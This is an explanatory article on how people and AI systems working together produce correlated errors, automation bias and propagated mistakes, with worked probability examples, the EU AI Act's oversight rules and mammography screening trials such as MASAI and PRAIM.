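# How people and machines working together produce systematic bias and pass errors on

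## What it means to treat people and machines as one system

A joint system is a set of people, machines and procedures that together produce a decision. A person who uses a spelling checker on a letter before sending it forms a small one with the program. The program underlines words that are missing from its dictionary, and the writer deals with those and then reads the letter for sense. Some mistakes still get through, and it makes no difference to the recipient which of the two should have caught them.

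Multiplying a spelling checker's miss rate by a writer's would probably underestimate how many mistakes get through when they work together, if each was tested on a separate batch of letters and the writer worked with the program switched off. One reason is that some mistakes are hard for both to catch. A simple spelling checker cannot catch "form" where the writer meant "from", because both are words, and a person can easily miss it because the sentence still looks right. The writer may also read less carefully after the program has run, since a page with no underlining looks finished. Testing the writer with the program switched off would not show this effect.

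In many decisions now made by hospitals, police forces, courts, employers and armies, software reads an image, scores a person or drafts a document, and somebody accepts, changes or rejects the result, often with other people involved as well. Such a joint system can do better than its best member would alone, which is called complementarity. This depends on how the parts affect each other as well as on how good each one is, so accurate software and a competent person don't guarantee it, though the usual argument for the arrangement assumes they do. A later section covers the pooled experiments on how often complementarity happens.

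### From lists of abilities to joint systems

People have asked which jobs to give to people and which to machines since at least 1951, when ten American psychologists wrote a research plan for air-traffic control, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. Machines were faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers came to call this comparison the Fitts list, and many took it as advice to give each function to whichever side does it better.

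The psychologists themselves had been more careful. They pointed out that nobody could foresee what later machines would be able to do. They also urged great caution about assuming that a person could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead.

Three decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used chemical plants and flight decks to explain what goes wrong with the recipe in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that a designer who automates every task a computer can do leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", the ones the designer could not think how to automate. The two most important are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so a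 formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

Bainbridge's argument about checking bears most directly on errors. Managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can specify the decision fully, the computer will make it faster than a person can and take more variables into account. The operator therefore cannot follow the steps as they happen, and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if managers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this decision, it is hard to see how the operator can judge the outcome reliably. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible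 task". She also doubted the standard remedies. For example, managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also mentioned a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Considering the person and the computer separately would not have predicted this result. Crediting earlier writers with the point, she concluded that the Fitts list was no longer sufficient because it did not account for how person and computer fit together.

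Some pairings work very well. In *Getting the right human-machine mix*, Collins (2017) quotes the design writer Don Norman on the electronic calculator. The person decides which problem matters and how to state it, and the calculator does the computing. Norman blames failures elsewhere on much the same habit that Bainbridge had described, of automating what can be automated and leaving the rest to people. But the calculator is an easy case, because problems start when people have to check the machine's work, and a calculator's arithmetic is so reliable that nobody has to check it.

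Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the alternative in a 2005 book on what they called joint cognitive systems. They studied the person and the machine as one unit and asked how well that unit controls what it is supposed to control. Where the unit ends depends on the purpose of the analysis. A study of braking can stop at the driver and the car, but a study of congestion has to include the road, the signals and the other drivers. Anyone who studies errors this way will want to know what share of them remains in the final decision, and will treat the components' test scores as partial evidence of it.

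### Kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes the usual psychological definition, in which the output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from a machine, as when the writer of the letter mistypes "definitely" and accepts the program's offer of "defiantly". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as happens with "form" and "from".

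Both sorts appear in experiments on visual search. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the American military, cites studies from 1999 and 2001 in which automation highlighted likely targets in a scene. People were more likely to choose a highlighted target even when it was wrong, and to miss targets that weren't highlighted.

The word "bias" has two meanings in this field. Automation bias is people's habit of deferring to machines, while systematic bias is error that leans in one direction and so does not average out over many cases. Automation bias can produce systematic bias, because a person who defers to a machine passes on any slant in its output. A person can also introduce systematic bias through selective override, which means rejecting machine advice more readily in some kinds of case than in others. For example, a bank clerk who overrules the computer's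 refusals for customers he knows, but never for strangers, adds a slant that the computer's scores may not have had.

A propagated error is one that passes from stage to stage and that people further along treat as established fact. If the letter states a wrong amount, the recipient's bookkeeper may copy it into the accounts. An auditor who compares the accounts with the letter will then find that they agree and confirm the wrong amount. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes the same pattern where people supervise several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can spread, grow and become hard to trace. The paper synthesizes other people's research and explains how errors can spread this way, but it does not measure how often they do.

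### How errors get past a check

Human and machine make correlated errors when they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. How much this matters follows from a basic rule of probability:

P(error passes) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses, given that the machine missed)

The second factor is the conditional miss rate, the share of errors missed by the earlier stages that the next check also misses. The formula holds for any pair and requires no assumptions. Mistakes occur when someone replaces the conditional miss rate with the person's general miss rate, which is what an ordinary test measures.

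In an invented example, a camera system inspects machine parts and misses 10% of the faulty ones, while a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the camera's, the reviewer also misses 20% of the faulty parts the camera let through, so 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of faulty parts pass both inspections.

Now let the misses have a correlation of 0.3. For two yes-or-no events, the correlation is the amount by which the chance of both happening exceeds the product of their separate chances, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Turning the definition round gives the chance that both miss:

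0.02 + 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056

So 5.6% of the faults pass, almost three times as many as before, and the conditional miss rate is 56% instead of 20%. The camera still misses 10% of the faults, and the reviewer still misses 20% over all faulty parts. A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it may sound, because the highest possible value with these miss rates is about 0.67, at which the reviewer would miss every fault that the camera missed. A designer would hope for a correlation below zero, which occurs when the reviewer is best at catching the faults that the camera is most likely to miss.

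Adding reviewers helps less if earlier approvals make them more likely to miss faults. Suppose two more reviewers look at the parts in turn. If all the reviewers err independently and each misses 20% of the faults that reach them, 0.08% of the faults survive. If each added reviewer instead misses 80% because the parts have already been approved, the 5.6% of faults that reach them falls only to about 3.6% (5.6% × 0.8 × 0.8).

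| Out of 10,000 faulty parts, number still undetected | If all misses are independent | If misses are correlated and later reviewers defer |
|---|---|---|
| After the camera | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the first reviewer | 200 | 560 |
| After the second reviewer | 40 | 448 |
| After the third reviewer | 8 | 358 |

If an employer tested the three reviewers one at a time, on parts that nobody had approved, each might catch 80% of the faults. That result would fit either column.

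People's and machines' errors can be correlated for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is shared difficulty, where some faults are hard for both cameras and people to see, even when they work separately. The other is influence, where the machine's verdict changes what the person does. Testing both separately on the same items and comparing their mistakes is enough to detect shared difficulty, but influence can be detected only when they work together.

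A large data set from October 2026 allows a rough look at both. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to AI models and to 416 paid raters, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a statement was factually right. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Without help, the human answer was wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions. They were both wrong on 22%, a conditional miss rate of 63%. The raters had not seen the model's answers, so influence cannot explain the overlap. Shared difficulty probably explains most of it, but mistakes in the reference answers would also make the raters and the model look wrong together, and Shi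 and colleagues required those answers to be only 90% accurate.

Other ratings came from people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the conditional miss rate rose from 63% to 79%. Accuracy improved on the questions Sonnet got right, which offset most of this loss in the overall figure. An organisation that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have concluded that the assistance made almost no difference, when the reviewers had become much worse at catching Sonnet's errors, which is what it needed them to do.

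Shi and colleagues compared conditions without isolating the effect of the assistance, so other factors may have contributed to the fall in corrections. They also chose tasks that current models do badly, so their miss rates will not carry over to a factory or a clinic. But older experiments, mostly on aviation, found a change in the same direction. According to the National Academies, when an automated adviser is wrong, the people working with it are 30 to 60% more likely to make an error than people who get no advice.

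According to the National Academies, a second opinion would make the whole system more reliable if the person and the machine decided in parallel, each without knowing the other's answer. Instead, people work in series, starting from the machine's recommendation and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it, so any error in the recommendation affects the check. The way the machine presents its output also affects what people choose. In a 2021 helicopter study, pilots given one computed flight path tended to follow it even when better ones were available, whereas pilots shown several options within the constraints of the flight were more likely to pick the best.

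Reviewers need not always work blind, without seeing the machine's answer. An independent second judgement takes as much labour as the first, and seeing the machine's answer helps people on the items it gets right. In the October 2026 data, raters scored 7.3 percentage points higher on those items when they saw Sonnet's candidates. Whether to show reviewers the answer depends on how often the machine errs and how serious an uncorrected error would be, so an overall accuracy figure is not enough to decide.

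### Why a shared bias survives averaging

Many joint systems produce a number, such as a price or a risk score, where the question is how far off the result is. A common way to combine two such estimates is to take their average. Let each have variance σ² (the usual measure of random scatter) and let their random errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², and halving the sum divides the variance by four, so the average has variance

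σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0 the average has half the variance of a single estimate. With ρ = 1 the second estimate adds nothing.

Averaging two estimates can reduce their random error, but if both carry the same systematic bias b, the average carries all of b, whatever the value of ρ, the correlation between their random errors. For example, a surveyor and a computer program might both value houses with a random error whose standard deviation is £20,000. The standard deviation of their average is about £14,100 if their errors are independent and about £17,300 if the correlation is 0.5. If both were trained on sales records that understate prices in one district by £15,000, their average will also be biased downwards by £15,000 there. Adding a third and a fourth valuer who used the same records would reduce the random error a little further but would not reduce the bias. Over a thousand houses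 in that district, the random errors largely cancel, while the shared bias adds up to £15 million.

Averaging helps when biases differ. If the surveyor were £15,000 too low and the program £15,000 too high, their average would be right. The benefit of a second estimate therefore depends heavily on where it comes from, and machine estimates are often based on data from people. The National Academies describe how human biases enter the data from which developers build a system, the system reproduces them, and its output then biases the people who use it. When a person's and a machine's estimates are linked in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

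### What the law requires of the human check

Lawmakers have mostly relied on human oversight, in which a person is meant to notice and correct a machine's errors. The most detailed general rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates a person's credit or identifies people from their faces at a distance.

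The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

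In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming a psychological tendency in a statute, which is unusual. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history does not explain why. They also find that the causes of the bias do not match how the law divides duties between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For instance, a hospital or a bank sets the workload and the deadlines, while much of Article 14 addresses the design of the product.

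Awareness is only part of what a useful check needs. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct (including their attention), and the intention to do the job. A stop button provides the power, and knowing about automation bias contributes to the knowledge, but neither does much for someone whose mind wanders because the task is uneventful. For medicine, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, add a requirement they call epistemic independence, and argue that the formal presence of a human in the loop is no substitute for it. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave to future research whether human and AI errors converge.

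Article 14 does not require anyone to measure the conditional miss rate. One of its rules partly addresses independence. Before a deployer acts on an identification by a remote biometric system, at least two competent people must each have "separately verified" the match. This keeps the first person from influencing the second, but the machine can still influence both if they begin by looking at the face it proposed. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

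As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, and were still working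 on the rest.

### Seven kinds of interaction

The seven cases that follow come from different fields and were chosen because people and machines affect each other differently in each. In breast screening, a specialist and a program read the same image, and hospitals can vary who reads first and what the second reader sees. In face recognition searches, the software suggests a suspect and the police must decide how much weight the match deserves as evidence. Judges and child protection workers receive a risk score that they are free to set aside, so the main concern is selective override. Experiments on hiring and similar judgements trace influence from people to AI and back. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a person was responsible for watching a machine that rarely failed. That case raises the problem of vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at detecting rare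 events the longer they watch for them. Invented legal citations passed from a text generator through lawyers and into court orders. The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved a military chain with many stages and little time.

The seven cases were picked for variety, and several became known because something went badly wrong. They can therefore show how errors combine and spread, but not how often this happens. The pooled experiments are the better guide to how common these errors are.

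## Reading mammograms with AI

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Germany does this. A clinic takes four images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

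Few women who attend screening have cancer. The 12 German sites in the study recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, took a tissue sample (a biopsy) from 10 and diagnosed cancer in 6. The other 36 went through the worry and the tests without having cancer. Radiologists also miss cancers, and some of these, called interval cancers, are found before the next screening, for instance because the woman notices a lump. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures for 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme found only 70 to 72% of cancers, even with two readers. Some of the rest were not visible on the images because they grew between screenings. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, so they also face the difficulty of watching for rare events, which the section on the Tempe crash covers.

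### How far readers miss the same cancers

Two readers find more cancers than one, but fewer than they would if their misses were independent. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a trial report from 2008, says that a second reading raised detection by 4 to 14% in several studies and by 10% in a pooled analysis. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which covers 1,254 cancers, the first reader found 68.6%. If the second reader's misses were independent of the first's, she would also find 68.6% of the remaining cancers, and detection would rise by 31%. A rise of only 10% means that she finds about 22% of the remaining cancers and misses roughly 78%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different programmes. Since the two radiologists work separately, most of the overlap in their misses must come from cancers that are hard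 for both to detect, including some that nobody could have seen.

The Norwegian researchers also ran an AI program on old examinations, scoring each from 1 to 10. The program gave the top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. If any score below 10 counts as a miss, the program missed 7% of the cancers that the radiologists found and 60% of those they missed, so their errors overlap a great deal. But it gave the top score to only about 9% of the examinations without cancer, so 40% is far better than chance, and a screening programme that acted on those scores might find some cancers that it now misses.

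A more accurate program does not necessarily help with the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of one commercial product, Transpara. The newer release gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

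### Early computer-aided detection

Hospitals have used software to help read mammograms since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for computer-aided detection. These programs mark suspicious spots for the radiologist to review. The United States had not widely adopted double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, so the program usually assisted only one.

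Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three American states installed the software. Their radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before the installation and 87.2% after it. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 84.0% of cancers with the software and 80.4% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Only 156 women had cancer in the period with the software, so the data cannot rule out a moderate gain. But a larger American study of digital mammograms, published by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015, also found no improvement. Radiologists in that study found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

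The main reason was probably the number of false marks. The early programs put up to four marks on an average examination, and for every mark that pointed to a cancer, radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 that did not. Misjudging even a small share of these would produce many needless recalls. The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, also rose from 28% to 37%. Some of these never become dangerous, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can lead to unnecessary treatment.

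### When the reader sees the machine's answer

Later experiments tested how a machine's suggestion affects a radiologist's judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes ratings from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

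| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the program's suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, so a program that tended to give false alarms would have biased them most.

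These figures overstate the danger in a clinic. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since it may be only one step away from the right one. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among very experienced readers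 it stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 such readings, but the result suggests that experience can give more protection than it did in the mammogram experiment.

The largest experiment of this kind used chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists and showed them X-rays either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI program's predictions, or both. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 30% chance that the X-ray showed a given abnormality. The researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

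The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate still. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the patient did not have the condition. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI had never seen, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

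Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, which are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not:

log odds after seeing both = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader would have b = d = 1 and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to her own reading. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, they gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was less than d) and treated it as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Treating the two as independent is a form of correlation neglect, which a later section covers.

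A radiologist can make both mistakes at once, as in this invented example. Suppose one patient in five has a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients who have it, so her odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI responded only to the same shadow, and its output is also four times as likely in patients with the condition. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the output as separate evidence, she multiplies by four again and reaches 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives it only half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies by the square root of four and reaches 2 to 1, or 67%. She is then still too confident, even though she trusts the AI less than she would trust independent evidence of the same strength.

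This may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found too little reliance on AI and Dratsch and colleagues found too much. The settings also differed. The chest radiologists had read about the program's accuracy and passed a comprehension test, while the mammogram readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct the two mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Their evidence comes from one academic program and from chest X-rays, but using a machine to allocate cases has since been tested on a large scale in breast screening.

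### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists.

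Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a correct all-clear. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This is close to the 45% reduction the rule would produce if a tenth of the examinations get two readings and the rest get one, for an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

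The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common, since most women in the AI group had only one reader. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met this standard but does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

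The 80.5% figure can easily give the impression that the AI group had far fewer missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers. With the panel's detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, this gives

AI group: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Control group: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(The second figure differs slightly from the published one because of rounding.) AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If the interval cancer rate had not changed, the extra detections alone would have raised the AI group's figure to about 78%. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

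There are signs that most of the gain was real. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel reads as evidence of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI detected a larger share of invasive cancers but not of cancers confined to the ducts. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the numbers are small and the researchers present them only as description. Small invasive tumours can also grow slowly, so only results from later screening rounds or data on deaths could settle the question.

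The Norwegian data give a rough idea of how many cancers the single reading might miss. Double reading had found 949 cancers there, of which 69 had scores below 10. In 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the cancer. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the cancers found at screening. The overall gain in MASAI was much larger.

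### PRAIM and the order of reading

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used a different arrangement in ordinary practice. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software from the company Vara. In the list of examinations waiting to be read, the software tagged more than half as "normal". It also had a warning ready, called the safety net, for about 1.5% of examinations. The warning appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

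The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the software, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found when neither did. Recalls did not rise, at 37.4 per 1,000 women with the software and 38.3 without it.

The two features affected the radiologists at different moments. The safety net's warning came after they had made a first judgement, so it could not influence that judgement. The software showed 2,233 warnings and the radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed, or about one for every 11 warnings. Early computer-aided detection did far worse, with nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that pointed to a cancer, although marks and warnings are not quite the same unit. The radiologists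 dismissed the other 1,156 warnings, and the study had not yet followed the women long enough to show how often this was a mistake.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they began reading, which could encourage omission errors. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, the software had classified 107,164 examinations as normal, but radiologists reported them without using the viewer that showed this. They found 25 cancers among these, about 23 per 100,000. Less careful reading of tagged examinations could explain the lower rate in the AI group, but radiologists in that group recalled women with tagged examinations slightly more often than the control group did (12.3 against 10.8 per 1,000),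 which counts against that explanation. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference may have another cause.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some of them read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for it. The correction matters a great deal, because without it the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were higher in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4). The result held up under several other adjustment methods, but none of them can remove every effect of the radiologists' choices. The software's maker is also listed among the authors' affiliations. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6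 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

### What could explain the better results

Both studies differ from early computer-aided detection in several ways that could have helped. Today's software raises far fewer false alarms. In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the tenth or so of examinations that the software scored as most likely to show cancer. In PRAIM, the software gave its most intrusive advice after the radiologist had reached a view. European screening programmes also hold consensus conferences, which can stop a false alarm before a woman hears about it.

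MASAI cannot show how much each feature contributed, because the AI group received them together. Its radiologists saw the score as well as the marks, and a score of 10 might make a reader search harder even if the marks added nothing. They also had fewer images to read, which may have left more time for the difficult ones. Separating these effects would take a trial with more groups, such as one whose readers are assigned by the score but never see it. This limitation matters little to a hospital adopting the whole arrangement, which MASAI tested as it would operate, but more to one that wants only the marks or only the saving in labour.

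MASAI does not contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues either. Its radiologists may well have made some errors by following the program, but the results with AI include those errors and were still better overall than the results without it.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from radiologists while they read, so that their judgements were independent of it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This is close to the parallel arrangement that the National Academies recommend, and it suggests that AI can be useful in screening without influencing the reader. The gain in detection was smaller than in MASAI or PRAIM, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the hidden results.

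### How the arrangement changes with use

A trial measures people and software at one point in time, and both can change later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for a suspicious score. Under a rule like MASAI's, a shift like this would change how many women get a second reader, even though nobody decided to change it.

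Radiologists' reliance on the software also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the program flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have begun to check less. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the rejections were correct.

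Prolonged use of AI might also make people worse at working alone, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether doctors used AI. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

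This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations almost doubled. The new patients may have differed from the old ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. There is also evidence on the other side. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different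 colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. If AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely that the doctors' habits changed, and that they searched less actively without a prompt because they had got used to having one. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused. The difference matters in practice because a habit might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

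The Polish figures also raise a problem for studies that compare work with and without AI. After the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with it and 22.4% of those they examined without it. Both rates were below the 28.4% from before the centres had AI, so comparing only the two later rates could overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some colonoscopy trials have this problem. The same could be true of PRAIM, where a typical radiologist read some examinations with the software and others without it. If using the software made radiologists less thorough without it, the control group's detection rate would have been too low. Comparing that rate with the same radiologists' results from before the software arrived would help show whether this happened.

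## Face recognition searches and mistaken arrests

When a camera has recorded a crime and police don't know who the culprit is, they can compare the culprit's face with a database of photographs, such as mug shots or driving licence pictures. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and ranks the stored photographs by how close their numbers are to those of the face in the recording. This produces a list of people who resemble the culprit, but it may not include the culprit. Radiologists examine the same woman whatever score a breast screening program gives her, whereas a face search determines whom the police look at, so everyone who checks the result is judging somebody selected for looking like the culprit.

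### From a camera image to an arrest warrant

A detective starts a face recognition search with a still from a video, often a poor-quality one. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a search in the St. Louis area for a man who had attacked a security guard. According to the software's manual, the image "needs to be high quality", but a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face. The program compared the still with more than 250,000 mug shots and returned the names and photographs of several people.

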